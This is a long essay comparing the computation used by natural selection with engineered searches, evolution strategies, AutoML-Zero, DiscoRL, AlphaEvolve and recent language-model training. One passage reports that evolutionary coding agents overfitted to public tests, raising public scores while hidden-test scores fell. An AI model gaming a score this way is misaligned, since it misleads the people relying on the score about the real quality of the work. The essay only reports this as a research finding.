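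A programmer who finds an improvement can copy it into every candidate program the same day, while even a useful mutation takes a long time to spread. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years in humans, to go from one individual in 10,000 to half the population. A mutation with a 10 percent advantage needs only 92 generations, but they cite a review of published studies that found fairly weak selection on most traits.

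Much of the selection on Earth has been for things a computer doesn't need. For example, parasites evolve ways past their hosts' defences and the hosts evolve new defences, so both keep changing and neither gets ahead, which biologists call a Red Queen's race. Shulman and Bostrom also mention metabolism, since computers run on electricity and their designers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power cells. But skipping that work doesn't reduce Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which already leaves out the billions of years in which cells evolved their chemistry.

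Natural selection also has no record of which mutations have already failed. A human baby has roughly 60 new mutations, and about 130 million babies are born each year, so each possible single-letter change to the genome's 3 billion letters occurs about once a year on average. Even a change that kills every embryo carrying it will keep recurring. A program could keep a list of fatal changes and never test one twice. It could also generalize from similar mutations, since an eleventh change to a gene is probably fatal if the first ten were.

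Finally, natural selection can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though some large change would improve it. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix. Appendicitis is life-threatening without surgery, so our ancestors would probably have done better with no appendix. But a small appendix gets infected more easily than a large one, so people partway to losing it would have been worse off. An engineer can work backwards from the goal and make several changes at once that would each do harm alone.

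Nobody knows how much computation evolution wasted, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Engineers would have to save 15 orders of magnitude to bring evolution's total down to the 10^26 FLOP of a large training run. We can't find the total saving by multiplying separate estimates for each inefficiency, because the inefficiencies overlap. For example, scoring candidates only on intelligence also ends the Red Queen's race.

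### One score per life

Besides the waste in what it tests, natural selection gets very little information from each test, only a count of descendants that depends partly on luck. Mathematicians would call such a test a black box. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a method submits a candidate and gets back either a score alone or a score and its gradient, with no information about how the box works.

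Suppose a network has n adjustable parameters and we can only measure its score. The obvious way to find the best direction is to change the parameters slightly, one at a time, and measure the score after each change, which takes n + 1 evaluations. We could instead change all the parameters at once, at random, and repeat this N times. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) works out how good a direction this gives.

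Let ĝ be the direction in which the score improves fastest, with length 1. Each random change εᵢ has n independent components with mean 0 and variance 1. We can split it into a useful part and a sideways part:

εᵢ = uᵢĝ + sᵢ.

If the change is small enough for the landscape to look like a straight slope, the score rises or falls in proportion to uᵢ, and sᵢ has no effect on it. Now weight each change by its score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight is then simply uᵢ, and the weighted average of all N changes is

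(1/N) Σ uᵢεᵢ = (1/N) Σ uᵢ² ĝ + (1/N) Σ uᵢsᵢ.

The average of uᵢ² is 1, so the useful part has a length of about 1 however many changes we try. Each sideways part has n − 1 random components. They partly cancel in the average, which leaves a typical length of

√((n − 1)/N).

The useful part of the network's movement is therefore as large as the sideways part only when the number of random changes is about equal to the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 random changes, the network moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction.

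Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradient, avoids this by using the arithmetic inside the box. In the formula (a × b + c)², with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the product is 6, the sum is 7 and the result is 49. Backpropagation works backwards from the result, which changes 2 × 7 = 14 times as fast as the sum. The result therefore changes 14 times as fast as c, 14 × 3 = 42 times as fast as a, and 14 × 2 = 28 times as fast as b. We calculate the 14 once and use it for all three inputs. In a large network, billions of parameters share intermediate results in the same way.

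Computing the whole gradient therefore takes only a few times as much computation as computing the score. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a guaranteed limit of six times and a typical figure of two to three, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a figure of often about four to five. The method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. For a billion parameters, it takes the equivalent of about three evaluations instead of roughly a billion, a ratio of 3 × 10^8.

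That ratio is for a single step, but theorems about whole searches give similar results. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), on a class of smooth, bowl-shaped problems, the best method that uses gradients is about n times faster than the best that uses only scores. In some other settings the factor is √n, which for a billion parameters is about 30,000. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) cites a result that random changes need at most n times as many steps as gradient descent on bowl-shaped problems. The error of a neural network isn't bowl-shaped, so these results are only a guide.

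### When most directions don't matter

In practice, random changes do much better than these figures suggest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced a method that adjusts a trained language model with two evaluations per step and no backpropagation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied random changes to every parameter in models with billions of parameters. Dailey and colleagues report that populations of 30 are enough.

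Moving sideways does little harm if the score hardly depends on the sideways directions. Suppose the score is sensitive to only r of the n directions, where r is called the problem's effective dimension. The sideways movement that matters then has a length of about √(r/N), so the search needs about r evaluations for a useful step instead of n. If r is 100, backpropagation reduces the computation by a factor of about 30, even in a network with a billion parameters.

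But these models had already done most of their learning by gradient descent, and a network with random weights may be sensitive to far more directions. Sideways steps can also add up, and *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that they may carry a model far from where it started. It therefore confines the search to a small space built from directions that reduce the error, which requires finding those directions first.

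### Why the ratio doesn't apply to evolution's total

The ratio of 3 × 10^8 compares two ways of adjusting the same network to improve the same score. Natural selection had a different task, which was to search for genomes that grow into good learners. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by this ratio gives about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, but that figure doesn't estimate how much compute evolution would have needed with better feedback.

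Backpropagation needs a formula linking every parameter to the score, but no usable formula links a gene to an animal's number of grandchildren, because the gene's effect depends on growth, weather and predators. Engineers have a similar difficulty in their own outer search, the search for better learning algorithms. They usually test an algorithm by training a model with it, which gives one score for the whole run. They can backpropagate through the training run itself, but the memory this takes grows with the length of the run. The enormous saving therefore applies mainly to inner learning, while the saving on the outer search is smaller and of unknown size.

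Natural selection is also better at following gradients than its reputation suggests. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points to an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in a population, W̄ is its average fitness, and G describes the amount of heritable variation in each trait and how the traits vary together. The equation describes a step up a gradient. The average shifts without anyone calculating the gradient, because individuals with more favourable traits leave more offspring. For neural networks, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that random mutation and selective acceptance become gradient descent plus random noise when mutations are very small.

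A large population can average out much of that noise. By Dailey and colleagues' formula, a species with more members than its genome has letters could get a fairly accurate direction every generation, if luck didn't add noise to the scores. But each step would still take an enormous number of lives. How many of those lives were unnecessary depends on the effective dimension of the problem, which nobody has measured for any stage of brain evolution. If only 1,000 genetic differences mattered at a time, an exact gradient would have reduced the number of lives needed by a factor of a few hundred.

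### What people add

Researchers rarely have a gradient for the design of a learner, but they can reason about a design before building it. For example, they can work out on paper that an idea needs too much memory and drop it without running anything.

Engineers often move ideas from one design to another. For example, residual connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers of a network, became popular in image recognition in 2015, and designers of language models had adopted them by 2017. By contrast, Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* points out that foxes can't borrow venomous fangs from snakes, because each lineage evolves separately.

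The choice of task can also save computation. Shulman and Bostrom think a well-chosen test could measure a candidate's competence with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. Their examples of simple settings include proving theorems and competing in game tournaments, neither of which requires simulating weather or predators.

Researchers can abandon a bad design early. Suppose they want the best of 1,000 designs, and training them all fully takes 1,000 runs. If they instead give each design 1 percent of a run and fully train only the best ten, the total is 20 runs. This fifty-fold saving depends on early results predicting later ones well, and some designs that start slowly end up ahead. Something similar happens in evolution, since many embryos with serious defects die before their brains have done much computation.

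### The case for natural selection

If engineers select a system using an artificial test of one task, it may be good at nothing else, as happened with AlphaStar. Animals had to cope with whatever the real world contained. Evolution had that world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, and tested vast numbers of animals in it at once. Engineers can save computation by using a simpler world, but only if that world still rewards general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think a purpose-built environment would probably work better than a copy of nature, though they had no experimental evidence for this.

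Evolution must also have exploited some regularity in the problem, because no search could succeed by trying so many possible genomes at random. A genome as long as ours could have about 10^1,800,000,000 different sequences. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived.

Part of the explanation is that evolution reuses what already works. Sex combines genes from two parents that both survived to reproduce. Bacteria take up DNA from other bacteria, so a useful gene can cross between lineages, at least in microbes. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene, and the spare copy can evolve a new function while the original keeps the old one. And when a mutation lengthens a leg, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit during development, without a separate mutation for each.

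Baum argues that the organisation of the genome is a valuable product of evolution, because it makes useful variations easier to find. Much of that organisation evolved before the first neuron, so Cotra's total doesn't include the work of finding it. An engineer who made random changes to a badly organised program could search far less efficiently than nature did. This counts against treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound, though it matters less if engineers write the learner themselves.

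Selecting harder for intelligence also has limits. Hledík and colleagues note that in plant and animal breeding, and in genetic algorithms, selection beyond a certain strength speeds up gains at first but reduces them in the long run, because the population loses variety.

A further reason for respecting evolution comes from medicine. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, observe that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. In the 2008 paper, Bostrom and Sandberg proposed that anyone with an idea for improving the human body should first ask why we haven't already evolved that way. They allow three kinds of answer:

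- Conditions have changed. A newborn's brain uses about 60 percent of its energy, and its head has to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits.
- We want something different from what selection favours. Greater mathematical ability might be good for us even if it never produced more children.
- Evolution couldn't make the thing at all. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the molecule that powers most enzymes, so no animal has diamond teeth.

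All three answers apply to building a machine. Data centres have far more energy than an animal could gather, the machine's designers want intelligence rather than reproduction, and Bostrom and Sandberg mention high-performance silicon chips as something evolution was unlikely to produce. The heuristic is therefore a stronger warning against tinkering with a brain than against building an artificial one. It also concerns the quality of evolution's designs, and evolution may have found even an excellent design through a very wasteful search.

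### Nature and engineering on the same measures

Whether an evolved design or an engineered one does better often depends on the measure, as it did with the albatross and the aeroplane. Commercial solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity. Crops typically store around 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches them as chemical energy, but unlike solar panels, they also build and repair themselves.

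The usual measure for brains and chips is operations per joule, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counts signals arriving at synapses, as one of Carlsmith's methods did, and assumes an average of 0.7 signals per second per synapse. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a higher range. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) goes higher still by assuming the brain performs 10^18 operations per second on 25 watts.

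| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, Olin-Ammentorp | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Brain, *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 4 × 10^16 |
| Nvidia R200 chip, peak rate (2026) | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| AI chips in sustained use (2026) | About 10^12 |

All of these estimates put the brain ahead of chips in sustained use, by anywhere from about 4 to 40,000 times. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the lead at about 30 to 3,000 times. The R200's peak rate is close to the lower estimates for the brain, but that rate assumes ideal conditions and numbers of only four bits.

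Machines do better when we compare the energy used per word. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and found that the models used less. Fetching a model's weights from memory takes a lot of energy, but one chip can answer many users at once, which spreads that energy among them. A brain is efficient without such batching, and Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of 170 AI chips and systems in the comparison.

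The brain is further ahead in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. That lead may come partly from a better learning algorithm and partly from better hardware. We can't tell from energy figures how much each contributes, or how much computation evolution needed to find either.

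Engineers are quickly catching up with the brain on energy per operation. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* uses a very high estimate for the brain and puts the graphics chips of 2012 six to seven orders of magnitude behind it. Against the same estimate, the chips of 2026 are three to five orders behind. Part of that gain came from calculating with less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well.

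## Experiments in which computers evolve programs and learning algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom could only guess how much of natural selection's waste a programmer could avoid. Experiments with artificial searches give some evidence. In each, a computer ran the search, but people decided what it could search through and how to score the results.

### Stepping stones in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved small computer programs on a platform called Avida. Each program copied itself, with occasional random errors, and competed with the others for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

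Programs that performed logic operations on strings of 32 binary digits received extra processing time, so they reproduced faster. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match and a 0 where they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, and eight simpler operations multiplied it by between 2 and 16. The researchers also ran versions of the experiment in which some or all of the simpler operations brought no extra processing time.

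| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. They failed because selection didn't preserve the parts from which other populations evolved EQU. In the population that the team studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. A single mutation completed this set of 35 instructions, 22 of which were also used for simpler operations.

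No particular stepping stone was essential, since some populations evolved EQU whichever one or two rewards the team removed. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler ability and more than halved the program's fitness. When the researchers undid that mutation in the program that had evolved EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. A search that rejected every harmful change would therefore have missed this route.

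The search took very little computation. Each population executed about 10^10 instructions, so one success took about 2 × 10^10, counting the populations that failed. When only EQU earned a reward, all 50 populations failed, after 5 × 10^11 instructions in total. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent, so removing the rewards for intermediate steps made each success take at least eight times as much computation, and possibly vastly more.

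Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an engineer has to supply those stages. This was easy for logic operations, because the team could count the elementary steps each one needed and double the reward for each extra step. Nobody has a comparable scale for general intelligence. The scale may not have to be exactly right, though, because populations evolved by other routes when stages were missing.

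### Rediscovering gradient descent

Avida's programs evolved fixed skills, but to replace what evolution gave a child, a search would have to find programs that learn. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for such programs using 65 basic mathematical operations, most of them familiar from school. The operations did not include calculus, so the search had to find any gradient calculation itself. Each candidate program had three parts, all initially empty, to set up its memory, make predictions and learn from the correct answers. The search repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with random changes, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

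Only about one in 10 million random programs learned to fit even a simple linear relationship better than a standard hand-written method did. Evolutionary search found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

In one experiment, candidate programs were tested on tasks whose correct answers came from a separate neural network. When each candidate faced a single task, the search found a program that already contained the right weights. When each candidate faced 100 tasks that all needed different weights, the search found a learning algorithm, consisting of a two-layer network and code to train it by gradient descent.

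However, the researchers had made that experiment much easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. They removed these restrictions for a harder test, in which programs learned to tell two categories of small photographs apart. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer network designed by hand. After further tuning, the best evolved program was right 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for the hand-designed network. The evolved program used several known techniques, such as rescaling each gradient to a standard length.

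People still designed much of the program's structure. They divided it into three parts, gave it memory for vectors and matrices, and had it process one example at a time. The program had no loops, so evolution had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. It also couldn't express convolution, which treats every part of a picture alike and had made image recognition practical.

Each of these 20 experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. The team reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, so each experiment could test at least 9 × 10^12 programs. If each core did about 10^10 FLOP/s, one experiment used around 4 × 10^19 FLOP to produce a result that researchers had reached decades earlier.

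The team also measured the speedup from two engineering improvements. Recognising programs that behaved identically, and reusing their scores, made the search four times as fast. Stopping unpromising candidates early sped it up by another factor of five. The combined factor of 20 is a little over one of the 15 orders of magnitude between evolution's total computation and that of one large training run. The comparison is a little unfair, because the search already lacked many of nature's other inefficiencies before these two improvements.

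### A learning rule that beat human designs

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, tries actions in a game or other environment and learns from the rewards it receives. Most methods rely on a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to ideas as basic as the value function.

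In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, largely answered the question. Their system, DiscoRL, uses a neural network as the learning rule, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first the network's weights are random, so the agents learn nothing useful. The team had many agents learn by this rule in different games, calculated how small changes to the rule would have improved their results, and adjusted the rule accordingly. The agents also made predictions that nobody had given a meaning, and some of these came to signal that large rewards were coming.

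The team trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. It also worked on two sets of environments that were not in its training, ProcGen, whose games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. The team then added both sets to the training to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three more games that neither had been trained on, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best hand-designed methods or were competitive with them. They also worked for agents with far more parameters than the agents used to discover them, and the discovered rule improved as the team added environments and computation.

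Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. At the peak speed of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per core, that is at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the lifetime anchor. The outer search brought Disco57 to its best form after about 600 million steps per game, only three times the 200 million steps for which the longest-lived agents trained. By contrast, evolution's computation amounted to about 10^17 human upbringings.

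Much of this efficiency comes from gradients. Oh and colleagues backpropagated through the agents' learning and built software to limit the memory this required. DiscoRL is therefore evidence that an outer search can take little compute when a gradient is available, but not that mutation and selection would have taken little too. The figures also leave out the team's earlier experiments and the human work of defining the kinds of rule the network could represent.

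Byrnes had expected people to write the learning algorithms. Here, people wrote the framework and the search found the rule, but the rule does not always beat hand-designed methods. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, on six tasks, using much smaller networks and shorter training than Oh and colleagues had used. Disco103 scored higher on two tasks and DQN on four.

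### When a language model proposes the mutations

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, keeps the cycle of variation and selection but has a language model suggest the changes. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any candidate. The language model receives the current program, some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, and a database stores promising results for later rounds (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as the system's fitness function.

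Mutation in Avida is blind, meaning that a copying error is no more likely to occur where it would help. AlphaEvolve's edits depend on which earlier programs scored well and on what the language model learned in training, including a great deal of human mathematics and programming. The user can also add instructions or research papers. In one example, the model suggests adding layers and a standard method of preventing overfitting to a small image-recognition network, as a programmer might for the same reasons. AlphaEvolve's selection is evolutionary, but before the search began, people had already worked out many of the ideas it tries.

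Better proposals greatly reduce the number of trials needed. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of proposals, so its users can spend about 100 hours of computing testing each one. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, 15 mutations turned a standard program into a much better one. By comparison, Avida's populations took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU.

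AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, took 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for about 75 percent and beat it for about 20 percent. It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on.

The number of proposals understates the resources the search needs. A few thousand are enough only because a company has already trained the language model, which takes about 10^26 FLOP for recent models. We can divide that computation among all the model's uses, but the search wouldn't work without it. People also do part of the searching. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

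Other developers soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. DeepMind has also applied AlphaEvolve to the outer search. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it found new learning algorithms for games in which players can't see all the information, and these beat the best existing methods.

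In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each run lasting 100 rounds, to find out where the gains come from. The winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. About 30 percent of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Unlike natural selection, these systems had a record of their failures, but they evidently made poor use of it.

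The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings by a conventional method, using just 24 tests per program. This matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the later evolution on those problems was therefore an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. The early rounds were harder to replace because they produced the program structure that the tuning relied on.

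### Evolving the weights of a language model

Researchers can also evolve a language model itself. An evolution strategy averages many random changes to a network's weights, with higher-scoring changes counting more. Most researchers thought this would fail on large networks, but it worked on models with billions of parameters, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* then proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) cites a comparison by Hoy, Wang and Pan, *Matching accuracy, different geometry*. As its title indicates, evolution strategies matched the accuracy of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that relies on gradients.

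Handling the random changes is a practical problem, because each copy needs as many random numbers as the model has weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces this burden with a method called EGGROLL. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. A full random change takes 16 million numbers. EGGROLL instead multiplies two thin matrices, A and B:

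E = AB^T/√r.

If A and B each have a single column (r = 1), only 8,000 random numbers are needed to specify the change E. One such change can alter the layer only in a very restricted way, but adding up at least 4,000 of them removes the restriction. The method therefore needs less computation per trial but relies on a large number of trials.

Matching reinforcement learning is an easier test for evolution than matching gradient descent at text prediction. When a language model learns to predict text, gradient descent uses an error signal for every word. Reinforcement learning often provides only one score for a whole answer, so a gradient method loses much of its usual advantage. Most of these experiments also began with models that gradient descent had already trained, so we can learn little from them about how much computation it would take to evolve a model from random weights.

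### Clune's proposal to let AI generate AI

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposed automating the whole outer search with an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for network architectures and learning algorithms and create the environments in which the learners train. He called the usual way of building AI the "manual" approach. He cited natural selection as an example of a simple algorithm that had produced general intelligence. He thought his approach might be the fastest way to general AI, though he allowed that the manual approach could succeed first.

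The experiments support the part of Clune's proposal that concerns learning algorithms. DiscoRL found a rule that competes with the best human designs, and AlphaEvolve found others. AlphaEvolve also blurs his contrast between the manual approach and using AI to generate AI, because its proposals come from language models that people designed manually. Those proposals improve as the models do, so progress in ordinary AI research also helps efforts to have AI generate AI.

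There is much less evidence about generating environments. Gaspard built GREMLIN for a small experiment in which he replaced DiscoRL's human-designed games with 16 games whose rules came from random neural networks. Discovering a learning rule took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with an untrained one on all 26 games he tested, including six that people had designed. But DQN beat it on most of the generated games and all six human-designed ones. The process also still depended on people, because Gaspard kept only games on which an existing learning algorithm did better than simple strategies. He thought the generator might still cover too narrow a range of problems.

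Clune's approach would need to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more capable designs. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years, partly because each new species creates new opportunities and dangers for others. The artificial searches had fixed sets of challenges. Avida rewarded nine operations, and the closely studied population could perform all of them by the 306th of its 344 mutational steps, after which no new operation would have been rewarded.

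A search can also level off because it can't express a better design, as AutoML-Zero couldn't express convolution. It can also level off because its scores stop being reliable. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of the programming problems checked. In one case the public score rose while the score on hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points. If a search keeps selecting for a faulty score, more computation may only produce better ways to exploit the fault. People currently deal with these problems by correcting the scores, widening the range of possible designs and adding tasks, as Oh and colleagues did when they gave DiscoRL harder environments.

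No experiment has evolved general intelligence from scratch. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because the experiments used far less computation than evolution did. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nervous systems take about three milliseconds to do as much computation as the whole Disco103 search.

A stronger objection to Clune's proposal is the amount of compute needed to test each candidate. Oh and colleagues could train many agents because an agent that plays Atari takes little compute to train. If we could tell whether a learner was generally intelligent only after a training run of 10^26 FLOP, testing 1,000 learners would take 10^29 FLOP. That is a trillion times less than the evolution anchor, but still a thousand times as much as a large training run. The search would take far less compute if designs that succeed in small tests also succeed at full size. AutoML-Zero's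 best program worked on pictures described by about ten times as many numbers as those it evolved on, and DiscoRL's rules worked in larger networks. But nobody has shown that general intelligence can be predicted from tests that small.

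## What language models show about the cost

Developers have trained large language models at full size, so nobody has to judge them by small tests. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Few companies publish such figures, so Epoch AI usually estimates them from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and its training data. If a company discloses none of these, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

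Some developers have probably gone beyond Grok 4 since then. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, assumes 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 percent of that speed for three months. That comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a rough guess for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same figure and projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028.

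| | FLOP | Compared with one upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Mythos (2026), forum estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 |
| All animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 10^17 |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human upbringing and 200 trillion times less than evolution. The first ratio is uncertain and could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000 across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain. The second is so large that even if it were off by several orders of magnitude, Grok 4 would still have used far less computation than evolution. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would take another twenty years to reach evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

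More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found through experiments.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The forum user gw (2026) infers in *gw's Shortform* that GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased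 relative is the model that solved "NS", apparently the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In software, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 14.5 hours. By November, METR's researchers found that such abilities were "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it in their full title. The newsletter Latent Space ran more than 20 billion tokens through GPT-6 Astra and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

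The same models do much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested them on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, Hong tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

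Results on freelance work are similar. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work on real projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8 percent for Fable 5. The rate is rising quickly, since the best agent managed only 2.5 percent when the index began, but Fable 5 still failed on most projects.

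Hong and colleagues explain why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Real work also requires a model to find out what the task involves and to use several tools. Proving a mathematical theorem may be far harder for a person than making a chart for a report, but the proof problem comes with a complete statement and a clear test of success.

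### Whether this is a second existence proof

We still have only one proven example of human-level intelligence in the full sense. Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who more cautiously called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". But a model that can't yet do an Epoch AI employee's job doesn't match people in virtually all cognitive domains, even if it is good at mathematics.

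But the models do show that a process other than natural selection can produce a system that does original research in mathematics, with a final training run of about 10^27 FLOP. In 2020, people could reasonably doubt this. The models also help with two weaknesses in the evidence from evolution.

The observation selection effect doesn't apply to the engineers' success with language models. People would still have existed if those models had never got past garbled sentences, so we can use that success as evidence without settling the dispute between SSA and SIA.

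The other weakness is that people have only one kind of brain. Wilbur Wright was encouraged that many different kinds of bodies could fly. A language model is very different from a brain. It has no body or childhood, and it is trained mostly to predict text. If it can still reason about mathematics, that ability probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neurons.

This second point is weaker evidence than insects and birds were for Wright, because language models learned from people, while birds didn't learn to fly from insects.

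### The inheritance objection

Nearly everything in a language model's training data came from minds that evolution had already produced. A critic can say that the models show only how little compute it takes to copy an existing solution. On this view, the 10^27 FLOP for a language model shouldn't be compared with the 10^41 for evolution, because evolution had to find the solution first.

The objection is correct about how much computation it takes to produce intelligence for the first time. We can't learn this from language models, because nobody has trained one in a world that contained no intelligence. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about how lucky evolution was.

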